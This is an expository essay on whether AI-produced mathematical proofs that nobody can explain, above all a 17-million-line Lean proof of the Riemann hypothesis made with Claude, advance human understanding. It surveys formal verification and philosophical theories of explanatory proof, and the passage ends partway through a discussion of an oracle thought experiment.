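# Whether AI solutions without explanation can advance human understanding: proof, explanation and the history of mathematics

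## The question: a correct result, and knowing why it is true

AI systems now produce correct mathematical results that nobody can explain. Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether these results add to human understanding of mathematics, now or later, or only lengthen the list of known truths. The question is older than AI, since people have often had a right answer well before they had a good reason for it. But its largest example dates from November 2026.

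On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code, and no paper in ordinary language came with it, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A day later the communities that maintain Lean, the language of the code, and its library Mathlib certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Programs had checked the proof, but no person had read it through. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

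Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a function on the complex numbers that encodes the primes. The hypothesis is that every input where this function equals zero has real part exactly 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if this is true, the usual estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is as accurate as it could be.

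### What a computer checks

A proof is an argument that a statement must be true, given other statements that mathematicians already accept. If you trace those statements back far enough, you reach axioms, the few assumptions from which the rest of mathematics starts. In practice, mathematicians write proofs in prose and formulas and leave out whatever a specialist can fill in. Other specialists then check the proof for gaps. For an important result, this usually takes months, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

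A formal proof spells out every step in a logical language, so that a program can check each one against the axioms and the basic rules of logic. Writing one used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human work, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). AI has made this faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days.

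A proof assistant is a program that people, and now AI systems, use to write and check formal proofs. Lean is the one most mathematicians use (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). A proof counts only if Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts it. On Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard described the process as translating what the user has typed down to the "bare-bones axioms of mathematics" and checking that it all holds up. Users don't have to start from the axioms every time, because a new proof can cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

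If a proof assistant's kernel works correctly, any proof it accepts shows that the statement follows from the axioms. But no program can determine whether the statement is the one people had in mind.

The Riemann hypothesis is a good example because its statement in Lean fits on one line. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* gives that line alongside an English version. The hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

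The clause about 1 looks odd because the zeta function has no value there. But a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, and the convention that 1/0 equals 0 gives Lean's zeta function an accidental value at 1. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount that Loeffler first announced the statement without that clause. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the accidental value happened to be 0, the "Riemann hypothesis" in Lean would be trivially false. A long and delicate calculation showed that the value is about −0.98, so the omission did no harm. Loeffler and Stoll warn that a similar slip could lead mathematicians to believe that an AI system had settled a famous conjecture when it had settled only an easy corner case.

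Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a cruder example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The post has a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement compiles even though no proof of it could. So a person has to read the statement, which is sometimes a big job. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians had proved on paper long before. Its statement in Lean depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions. These include the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

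For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities first checked that Alpöge's code proved the right statement. They used Mathlib's own statement, which experts had already vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers then checked the proof itself. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that more than one was used because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and a bug in one checker will hopefully be missing from the next. Breitner built one of the checkers, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that set theory itself is consistent. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), calls even this "not bulletproof" in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, because the software that turns the checker into a running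 program might also have bugs.

Those doubts are small. The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis is now about as good as evidence in mathematics gets, but it contains no hint that a person could use to explain why the zeros lie where they do.

### Justification, explanation and understanding

Someone who types 37 × 43 into a calculator and gets 1591 is justified in believing the answer, because calculators are reliable. Justification is what entitles us to believe that a statement is true or that a method is reliable. Here it would be just as strong if the correct answer were a different number and the calculator showed that number.

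An explanation is an account of why a statement is true. For example, 37 is 3 below 40 and 43 is 3 above it, so 37 × 43 is 40 × 40 − 3 × 3, which is 1600 − 9, or 1591. Understanding is a person's grasp of that reason. It shows when they can work out 48 × 52 in their head, or see that the method won't help much with 37 × 44, where the midpoint isn't a whole number. A child who has never multiplied two brackets together could read the explanation and still not understand it.

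One might think that proofs are different, and that anyone with a proof in hand already knows why the theorem is true. The philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, has an example to the contrary. 5 is a sum of two squares (2² + 1²) and so is 13 (3² + 2²). Their product, 65, is one as well: 7² + 4². This always happens, and school algebra is enough to prove it. If the numbers are *a*² + *b*² and *c*² + *d*², then multiplying out shows that

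(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)².

Anyone can check this. The trick is to add and subtract 2*abcd* halfway through, but the calculation doesn't show why anyone would think of doing so or why it should work. Avigad thinks the proof "leaves the result mysterious".

The alternative uses complex numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is a square root of −1. The norm of such a number is the number times its mirror image, (*a* + *bi*)(*a* − *bi*), which equals *a*² + *b*². The sums of two squares are therefore exactly the norms of these numbers. Since −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*, and swapping them leaves the rules of arithmetic unchanged, the mirror image of a product is the product of the mirror images. The norm of a product is therefore the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is also a norm,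 and hence a sum of two squares.

Both arguments justify the theorem completely, but a reader who has followed the one with complex numbers can do more afterwards. They can easily see why 65 is also 8² + 1², because replacing one of the two complex numbers with its mirror image changes the product but not its norm. The same reasoning, with *i* replaced by a square root of −2, proves a new theorem about numbers of the form *a*² + 2*b*². It also suggests that the pattern might fail for sums of three squares, because the argument would need a number system with three parts and a norm that behaves the same way, and none exists. The pattern does fail, since 3 and 5 are sums of three squares but their product, 15, is not.

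The distinction between showing that a result is true and explaining why is not perfectly sharp. The algebraic proof gives a useful formula for the two new squares, and a clever reader could find 8² + 1² by changing its signs. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a proof explanatory. But mathematicians plainly want more than justification, since they keep publishing new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts. Henri Poincaré, whom Avigad quotes, observed that almost all of them want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another, and don't think they have understood the proof until they do.

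Avigad proposes that understanding is a matter of abilities. On this view, saying that a student understands complex analysis means saying what kinds of problem the student can solve. This makes understanding testable, which is a great advantage here. But a person can learn a procedure by rote and get right answers without knowing why they are right, and researchers in education distinguish the ability to carry out a calculation from knowledge that carries over to new settings. A fair test of understanding therefore has to use problems that differ from those the student practised. Avigad is also willing to apply the word to neural networks, but the dispute over AI proofs is about human understanding, so whether Claude in some sense understands the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't settle it.

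### Three questions in place of one

In August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that mathematicians might soon have a computer-checked proof of an important theorem that "no human understands well enough to explain". Tao's explanation of why this is new is that mathematicians have many goals, and progress on one used to usually bring progress on the others. Whoever solved a hard problem tended to develop a technique, other people learned it, and it eventually entered textbooks. A solved problem was therefore a decent sign of progress on the other goals. AI systems can produce a solution and check that it is correct without making this other progress. The remaining work is to communicate the proof, digest it (simplify it, explain it and build it into what people know), and finally work it into the standard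 theory of the subject. Tao thinks this last stage is the slowest and the most valuable.

Mathematicians had begun on the Riemann proof within days. The statement that certified it ends with the hope that others "will help explain the new ideas", and on 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk on it, described in Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. This makes it clear that "do unexplained results advance understanding?" is really several questions, and that the answers could differ:

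1. Does an unexplained result add to anyone's understanding by itself?
2. Does it lead people to an explanation later?
3. Does it help or hinder the people who would otherwise have looked for one?

A result that teaches nobody anything when it appears could still start the work that leads to an explanation, and it could discourage other people at the same time. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by seven mathematicians who work on formal proof, gives examples relevant to both possibilities. It reports that the community went on to build on an OpenAI result about distances between points and an Anthropic result about the zeros of the zeta function. But when OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a mostly incomprehensible text and a formal proof as evidence that it was correct, mathematicians worried that attention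 to correctness alone would discourage the exploration that the prize for that problem was supposed to encourage. The first two results don't show what happens when a result arrives with no usable explanation, because the paper singles them out as work done well that contributed to understanding from the start.

Each question needs different evidence. Whether a bare result adds understanding depends partly on what understanding is, so philosophical argument is relevant, as are experiments in which people receive answers without reasons. Whether an explanation comes later is mainly a historical question. The relevant cases are the calculus, other methods that worked before anyone could justify them, the computer proofs of the last fifty years, and the AI results of 2026, most of which are only months old. The evidence on whether people are helped or put off is the thinnest, and comes from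 experiments on learners and mathematicians' reports about their own work.

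## Philosophical argument: what makes a proof explanatory

Avigad's two arguments about sums of two squares prove the same theorem, but only the one that uses complex numbers seems to show why it is true. Knowing what that proof has and the other lacks would let us ask whether a machine's proof has it too. Philosophers have three well-known theories of what makes a proof explanatory, each of which works on some examples and fails on others.

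Aristotle already distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact", which also give the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) describes the complaint of Proclus, a later commentator on Euclid, that some of Euclid's proofs fell short of the second standard. To prove that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles, Euclid extends one side and uses the exterior angle this creates. But the angles have the same sum even if nobody extends the side, so Proclus thought the exterior angle was only a sign of the result. In the nineteenth century Bernard Bolzano tried to rebuild parts of mathematics using proofs that gave the grounds of their theorems. This led him to a new proof of the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function that is negative at one point and positive at another must be zero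 somewhere in between.

### Sixteen numbers divisible by 37

The philosopher Marc Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, uses an example that needs only school algebra. A calculator keypad has 7, 8, 9 in the top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle and 1, 2, 3 at the bottom. Typing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a "calculator number", such as 123321 from the bottom row or 951159 from a diagonal. Each of the eight lines can be typed starting from either end, so there are sixteen calculator numbers, and all of them are multiples of 37.

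You can prove this by doing sixteen divisions. 123321 is 37 × 3333, 951159 is 37 × 25707, and the other fourteen numbers are also multiples of 37. That leaves no doubt, but the result now looks even stranger.

The other proof starts from the fact that the digits in any line are equally spaced. Call them *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*, where *d* is negative if the digits go down. The calculator number is then

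100000*a* + 10000(*a* + *d*) + 1000(*a* + 2*d*) + 100(*a* + 2*d*) + 10(*a* + *d*) + *a*.

Collecting the terms gives 111111*a* + 12210*d*, which is 1221(91*a* + 10*d*). Since 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37, every calculator number is a multiple of 37, whichever line it came from.

Lange says that the second proof explains the result and the first doesn't, and it's hard to disagree. The harder problem is to say what makes the difference.

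### Steiner: vary the property and watch the theorem change

Mark Steiner's paper *Mathematical Explanation* (1978) started the modern debate. Steiner argues that an explanatory proof uses a characterising property of something in the theorem, meaning a property that distinguishes that thing from the rest of its family. The proof must also make it evident that the result depends on this property. If you substitute another member of the family, "the theorem collapses" (quoted by Victor Gijsbers), and you should be able to see how the theorem changes as you vary the object.

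The calculator numbers pass this test easily. The characterising property is the equal spacing of the digits. Suppose the third digit is off by *e*, so that the digits are *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d* + *e*. The same algebra gives 1221(91*a* + 10*d*) + 1100*e*. Since 37 doesn't divide 1100, the number is a multiple of 37 only if *e* is, and for single digits that means *e* = 0. So 124421 isn't a multiple of 37, and neither is any other number of this form with unequally spaced digits. You can also vary the number of digits. Four equally spaced digits, typed forwards and then backwards, always give a multiple of 1111, such as 12344321 = 1111 × 11111. The sixteen divisions don't show either result.

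Steiner (1999), in the mailing-list post *Sum of the first n positive integers*, points out that a proof of Pythagoras' theorem behaves in much the same way. A perpendicular line from the right angle to the longest side cuts the triangle into two smaller ones with the same shape as the whole, and their areas add up to its area. Areas of figures with the same shape are proportional to the squares of their corresponding sides, so the squares on the two short sides add up to the square on the longest. If you change the right angle slightly, the two smaller triangles no longer account for the whole area. Calculating the difference gives the law of cosines, which holds for every triangle.

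*The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation* (Hafner and Mancosu, 2005) gives the best-known counterexample, which concerns infinite series. A series converges if its running totals approach a finite number. A common test for a series of positive terms *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … compares how fast its terms shrink with how fast those of a known convergent series shrink. In 1835 Ernst Kummer published a test that seemed to need no known series for comparison. For any positive numbers *B*₁, *B*₂, …, the series converges if *Bₙ* × *aₙ*/*aₙ*₊₁ − *Bₙ*₊₁ tends to a limit above zero.

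Mathematicians were baffled that Kummer's test works with any numbers *Bₙ*. In 1916 Alfred Pringsheim offered what he called "the true reason", which is that every choice of numbers leads to a convergent series for the usual comparison. If the series of reciprocals 1/*Bₙ* converges, Kummer's test is just the usual comparison with that series. If it diverges, Pringsheim showed how to use it to construct another series that converges, and the usual comparison works with that one.

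This looks like a good explanation, but Steiner's theory can't account for it. The proof is about an arbitrary sequence, and any property that picked out one sequence would stop it from being arbitrary. The property "either converges or doesn't" doesn't help, since it is true of every series, just as "even or odd" is true of every whole number.

Another mathematician, Konrad Knopp, wrote that a very short proof by Otto Stolz in 1885 had first made the test "fully intelligible", but Pringsheim thought that essentially the same proof only verified the result. Steiner's theory faces a problem whichever of them was right, because Stolz's proof has no characterising property either. But if two experts can disagree about which proof explains a theorem, it is risky to treat one expert's verdict as a fact that theories have to fit.

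### Kitcher: few patterns, many conclusions

In Philip Kitcher's theory, which applies to both science and mathematics, people understand more when they can derive many conclusions using the same few patterns of argument. The patterns also have to be strict, because a pattern like "assume it and conclude it" would otherwise cover everything. An argument explains if its pattern belongs to the collection that best balances these demands.

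The algebraic proof about the calculator numbers does well here. Its pattern is to write a number in terms of its digits, collect terms and look for a common factor. The same pattern gives the school rules for divisibility by 9 and 11, and the result about four digits and 1111. But long division is also a single pattern, and it works for any two whole numbers, so it surely belongs in any economical collection too. It isn't clear, then, why using it sixteen times doesn't explain the result.

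Lange makes a similar objection using geometry. You can prove a huge number of theorems about figures by putting the figures into coordinates and working through the algebra. This method is about as unifying as a method can be, but the resulting proof doesn't show which feature of the figure mattered.

In 2008 Hafner and Mancosu tested Kitcher's theory on theorems about real closed fields, which are number systems that obey the same basic algebraic laws as the real numbers. A common shortcut is to prove such a theorem for the real numbers only, then cite a general principle that extends it to all the other systems. Gregory Brumfiel wrote a book on the subject and refused to use the shortcut, arguing that such proofs "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it" outside the real numbers. Hafner and Mancosu compared three methods of proof in this area and, according to the Stanford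 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that Kitcher's theory conflicted with the mathematicians' own judgments about which proofs were explanatory.

In Kitcher's defence, he was asking how to organise a whole body of knowledge, not how to tell explanatory proofs of a single theorem from unexplanatory ones. But this means his theory has less to offer on what separates the two calculator proofs. People can see that difference from the proofs themselves, without surveying the rest of mathematics.

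### Lange: what is striking about the result

According to Lange, people ask "why?" when a feature of a result strikes them, such as a symmetry, surprising simplicity, or the fact that many different cases turn out the same. On this view, a proof explains the result if it derives that feature from a similar feature of the set-up.

The calculator example is striking because all sixteen numbers share the factor 37. The algebraic proof derives this from another property they share, equally spaced digits, which results from the keypad's layout. Dividing each number by 37 separately also proves the result, but it doesn't use any property the numbers have in common.

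In another of Lange's examples, suppose you choose a number *p* at random between 0 and 1, then toss a coin 2000 times that lands heads with probability *p*. The probability of exactly 1000 heads is 1/2001, as it is for every other number of heads from 0 to 2000. You can prove this with a page of calculus in which almost everything cancels at the end. The mathematician Paul Zeitz thought that this proof "magically produced" the answer and preferred a different one. In that proof, you make each toss by choosing another random number between 0 and 1 and calling it heads if it is below *p*. You have then chosen 2001 numbers in the same way, including *p*, and the number of heads is how many of the others fall below *p*. Because of this symmetry, *p* is equally likely to have any rank among them, from smallest to largest, so each count of heads is equally likely.

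On this theory, a proof explains only relative to what people find striking. Suppose you are happy that the calculator numbers share a factor but want to know why it's 37. A different proof is probably better. The number 123321, for example, is 123 × 999 + (123 + 321). When the digits are equally spaced, a three-digit number and its reversal always add up to 222 times the middle digit. Both 999 and 222 are multiples of 111, which is 3 × 37. Lange accepts that extraterrestrials who found different features striking ought to count different proofs as explanatory. But once the feature is fixed, whether a proof uses it doesn't depend on taste.

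Lange's theory has two main problems. First, mathematicians often want to know why a result is true even when nothing about it is especially striking, as Hafner and Mancosu found when they collected examples from published papers. Second, the notion of "a similar feature" is loose. For example, Lange explains why the non-real roots of a polynomial with real coefficients come in pairs by the fact that *i* and −*i* are interchangeable, as in Avigad's second proof, but Bueno and Vivanco, in a 2019 reply, doubt that the feature Lange points to is a symmetry at all. Lange admits that the theory's notions are "fairly elastic" and sees this as a way to cover many kinds of case, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

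### The dispute over induction

The most persistent disagreement is about proof by induction, a method that students learn at school. Such a proof shows that a statement is true for 1, and that if it is true for any number then it is true for the next. One example is the proof that the sum of the first *n* whole numbers is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. For *n* = 1 the formula gives 1, which is right. If it is right for *k*, then the sum up to *k* + 1 is *k*(*k* + 1)/2 + (*k* + 1), which equals (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2, so it is right for *k* + 1 too.

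Kitcher thought this proof by induction explains the formula, and so did the philosopher James Robert Brown, who argued that the step from each number to the next best characterises the whole numbers. Steiner disagreed, partly because you usually have to know the formula before you can prove it by induction. He preferred a proof in which you write the sum forwards and then, underneath, backwards. Each of the *n* columns adds up to *n* + 1, so twice the sum is *n*(*n* + 1). You can adapt this proof to any equally spaced list of numbers.

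Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, tried to settle the matter without relying on anyone's theory or intuitions. You could just as well start at 5, where the formula gives 15, and then prove an upward step and a downward step. That would also cover every number. Lange's argument is roughly this:

1. If the ordinary proof explains the formula, then its being true for 1 helps to explain why it is true for 5.
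2. If the proof that starts at 5 explains the formula, then its being true for 5 helps to explain why it is true for 1.
3. The proofs differ only in where they start, so either both explain or neither does.
4. Explanations can't go in a circle, so they can't both explain.

Therefore neither does.

Philosophers have attacked nearly every part of this argument. Baker (2010), in *Mathematical induction and explanation*, rejects the third step on the grounds that the proof from 5 needs a downward step that the ordinary proof does not, and that the ordinary proof is the only inductive proof with just two parts. Baker compares the extra step to the stock philosophy of science example of explaining why salt dissolved by mentioning that the water was hexed. Dougherty (2017), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, also denies that there are two rival explanations. Others deny the assumption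 behind the first two steps, that whatever explains a general statement also explains each of its instances.

Baker's objection is a good reason to doubt the argument, though it would be odd if one unnecessary step could stop a proof from explaining anything. Baker doesn't claim to have shown that inductive proofs do explain. Lange has also softened his position. In the 2009 paper, he concludes that none of the inductive proofs that can be restarted in this way are explanatory. In the 2016 paper, he discusses the theorem that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 6. This is true because at least one of the three is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. The inductive proof handles 1 × 2 × 3 separately and all the other products together, and Lange now places it somewhere between an explanation and a proof with no explanatory power.

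It seems more plausible that proofs explain to different degrees than that each one either does or doesn't. But philosophers can't agree on whether even a three-line proof is explanatory, so their intuitions are weak evidence for any general theory of explanation.

### Doubts about the whole idea

In 1987 Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued that no proof is explanatory in itself. People want different things from a proof, such as a clear strategy or some extra information, and they call a proof explanatory if it gives them what they want. Resnik and Kushner used the standard proof of the intermediate value theorem against Steiner's theory. They found it hard to see how anyone could understand this proof and still ask why the theorem is true. But the proof fails completely if you replace the real numbers with, say, the rational numbers, so his theory can't count it as explanatory.

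An explanation has to be an explanation to someone. *On the word because in mathematics and elsewhere* (2023) has a nice example about light bouncing off a mirror. The shortest path from one point to another via the mirror meets and leaves it at the same angle. You can see this by reflecting half of the diagram through the mirror, which turns the shortest path into a straight line. A professional would hardly notice this, but the author describes it as having been "a revelation, an explanation" when they had very little mathematical experience.

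Resnik and Kushner were also wrong to claim that mathematicians rarely describe themselves as explaining things. Hafner and Mancosu quote many papers in which mathematicians set out to explain a mathematical fact, including one about a sequence with properties that "cry out for explanation". People also want things other than explanation from a proof. You might want to see all sixteen divisions written out, but you would still not know why 37 kept appearing. So the sceptics are right that readers matter, but they haven't shown that nothing else does. Lange's theory already allows for much of what they say, since different things strike different readers.

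Mathematical explanations may not have to be proofs. D'Alessandro, in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, calls the assumption that they do "proof chauvinism" and argues that it is false, using Galois theory's account of which polynomial equations are solvable. In an older example, Cardano, Euler and others had found separate tricks for solving equations of the third and fourth degree. Around 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange explained why these tricks all worked by showing that they were the same underlying method. Mathematicians already knew that the tricks worked, but Lagrange gave them a better understanding of what they were doing. An explanation of an AI result could also take this form, without anyone shortening the original proof.

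### Long machine proofs, and theorems that may have no explanation

None of these theories rules out a proof as explanatory just because it is long, but they differ on what would make a proof of several million lines explanatory.

Steiner's theory requires the dependence on a characterising property to be evident, and almost nothing in such a proof is evident to a person. A proof assistant could help a little. If you change an assumption in Lean, it reports which lines no longer work, which shows where the proof uses that assumption. But the theorem might still be provable in another way after the change, and a list of ten thousand broken lines would give a person little insight.

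On Kitcher's theory, a proof could be explanatory even if nobody had read it, because what matters is whether its patterns of argument also work for many other theorems or it relies on steps that are useful only once. This is strange, since Kitcher cared about patterns because people understand things by seeing connections. An unread proof at most contains connections that someone might see later.

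On Lange's theory, whether a proof explains a theorem depends on what is striking about the theorem. The striking thing about the Riemann hypothesis is that infinitely many zeros all lie on a single line. A proof would explain this if it derived it from something equally simple that the zeros have in common. A proof that instead ruled out the alternatives with a long series of estimates and special cases would leave the line as mysterious as before. Baker gives a small example of the same problem. Checking each of the 98 even numbers from 4 to 198 proves that they are all sums of two primes, but gives no idea why. However, a proof can be long without relying on many cases. A huge formal proof might contain a short argument that shows why the theorem is true, along with a lot of routine checking.

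If Resnik and Kushner are right, whether a proof is explanatory depends on who it is for. An engineer who only needs the theorem may be satisfied by a proof that doesn't satisfy a number theorist looking for new methods. In a more recent theory, Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos define explanations as whatever produces understanding. They expect an explanatory proof to draw attention to its important parts and to avoid overloading the reader's working memory. A file of a million lines can't do this for any reader.

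So a formal proof of this size is at best a place to look for an explanation. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) go further in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* and argue that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics.

It is also possible that some results have no explanation. The number *e*, the base of natural logarithms, begins 2.718281828, with 1828 appearing twice in a row. Anyone can prove this by calculating *e*, but mathematicians regard it as a coincidence. Lange agrees, because the usual formulas for *e* have nothing to do with base 10, so no proof from them derives the repetition from a similar feature. Kitcher's theory has more trouble with this case, since the standard way of calculating *e* is a good general pattern. In other cases, it is hard to know what asking why would even mean, as when someone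 has calculated that the integral of *x*³ − 5*x* + 2 from 1 to 3 is 4.

Morley's theorem is a more worrying case. If you divide each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, the two dividing lines nearest each side meet at a point, and the three points form an equilateral triangle. There are several proofs, but Lange knew of none that showed where the symmetry came from, and he suggested that the theorem might have no explanation.

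On Lange's theory, a striking theorem has no explanation only if none of its possible proofs is of the right kind, and nobody can check them all. Kummer's test went fifty years without a proof that Knopp found intelligible, and more than eighty without one that satisfied Pringsheim. So a few months without an explanation of an AI result is very weak evidence that none exists. But some of these results may have no explanation, like the digits of *e*, and people who work through their proofs will find shorter proofs but no reason why the results are true.

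## Philosophical argument: what an unexplained result is worth

Suppose a machine proves a theorem and nobody can explain why it is true, either because they haven't looked for long enough or because no explanation exists. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about how much the theorem is worth. Some think it is worth very little until someone explains it, while others think it is a clear gain because mathematicians now know something new.

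### Thurston's measure of success

Much of the case against unexplained results goes back to the topologist William Thurston. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, Thurston (1994) asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He thinks it would be wrong to start by asking how they prove theorems, because that assumes progress consists of proving theorems. He measures mathematicians' success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively" about the subject.

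Thurston gives the example of a person new to computers who prints out the first 10,000 primes, then finds that they really wanted to understand something about primes, not to have the list. He thought the same desire for understanding lay behind the controversy over the four colour theorem, which mathematicians proved with the help of a computer in 1976.

The argument is short:

1. Mathematics succeeds to the extent that people come to understand it better.
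2. Learning that a theorem is true, without learning why, doesn't help anyone understand it better.

Therefore an unexplained result isn't a success, or at least not yet.

The second premise is plausible for a single answer, but many answers together can be more useful. In the early 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a computer with 5 kilobytes of memory to study the rational solutions of cubic equations in two variables. Its output came without explanation, but it led them to a conjecture that an essay in Boston Review ranks among the most influential of all time. So a list of 10,000 primes can be useful to someone who finds a pattern in it.

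The first premise is too strong if it makes understanding the only measure of a result's worth. An engineer who needs to know that an algorithm always finishes can learn this from a proof, even an incomprehensible one. But Thurston was writing about what mathematicians are trying to accomplish, and few of them would probably be satisfied with a proof they couldn't understand.

### Is it a proof at all?

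Four days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argued in *After Math* (2026) that a machine hasn't really solved a problem if all it produces is a formal proof. They distinguish two notions of proof. A proof in the logical sense is a valid deduction that a program can check. A proof in the intelligible sense contains ideas that people can grasp, pass on to other experts and use to make further progress. They argue that a real solution has to be a proof in both senses. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated deduction without first having some of the ideas that made the theorem true.

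They compare OpenAI's result to the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything. This is a little unfair, and they immediately admit that OpenAI provided far more than a one-word answer. They also call the formal proof a genuine contribution, because it makes the result certain. They accept that ideas without a complete proof are a problem too, and give one of Thurston's own theorems as an example. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 that a great insight with incomplete proofs could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration".

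After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, added a point about trust. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Proofs are special because they give you a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word.
2. A proof gives you such a reason only if you could, in principle, follow it and check it yourself.
3. Nobody can follow 17 million lines of Lean.

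So the Lean file lacks what makes proofs special.

A definition can't show which sense of "proof" mathematicians should care about. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition, which is in effect that of a formal proof. It doesn't require a reader, so a formal proof of any length qualifies. De Toffoli and Duede already agree that such a file is a proof in the logical sense, so quoting the definition doesn't answer them.

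A better reply is that mathematicians rely every day on theorems whose proofs they have never read. The mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, answers that an ordinary unread proof is like a promissory note, since anyone with the right training could read it, while a theorem whose proof nobody could ever read is more like an article of faith. He calls a statement "revealed" if it is certifiably true, but the people who hold it cannot understand it and rely on the authority of whoever or whatever certified it. He fears that mathematicians will accept theorems as medieval congregations accepted doctrine, with Lean in place of Latin and AI companies in place of the Church.

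This exaggerates the role of authority. Once a formal proof is public, it doesn't matter who made it or whether they are honest. You can run it through an existing checker or write your own, and the company that produced the proof has no influence over the result. You still have to trust your computer, but people trust scientific instruments without relying on faith. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one" and that AI is changing this. If so, mathematicians will know some theorems the way astronomers know about distant galaxies, which many of them may dislike but which doesn't require taking anyone's word.

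The argument about trust therefore looks weak, but none of this answers the complaint that nobody has learned any ideas from the proof. The number theorist Peter Sarnak, whom Gamburd quotes, raised the prospect of "knowing that statements of great interest to us are true" without understanding why, and thought that mathematicians would then have to rethink what mathematics is. Sarnak proposed a test in which a prover has to settle a conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan's without access to existing mathematics. He predicted that the prover would fail, as it would with most theorems whose known proofs depend on theories that people have built.

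If Sarnak is right, machines would need human theories to prove deep theorems, so their proofs would at least contain some ideas that people already know. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof started from a program of human work on related equations, so it didn't test his prediction.

A proof made with a machine's help can still be intelligible. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also used AI in their work on Navier–Stokes, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. OpenAI's proof had 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and when Gamburd wrote, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all the text.

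### An oracle for every question

Weatherall and Wolfson argue against the idea that correctness is what makes proofs valuable. They call a proof correct if someone could turn it into a formal proof, and epistemically valuable if it is well suited to the jobs that proofs do in mathematics. They argue that a proof can be one without being the other.

Incorrect proofs can be valuable. As a small example, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He took the differences between consecutive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61 and so on), hoping to see why none of them is a cube. He then saw that the differences between those numbers (12, 18, 24) went up in equal steps. By experimenting, he found that if you keep taking differences of the *n*th powers, you eventually get the same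 number every time, and that this number is *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. He didn't prove anything about Fermat's theorem, but he learned a lot.

For the other half of their claim, they draw on a thought experiment that Yehuda Rav published in 1999. In it, an oracle can correctly tell you whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would doom mathematics. Mathematicians come up with new methods and concepts while looking for proofs, and with the oracle they would have no need to look.

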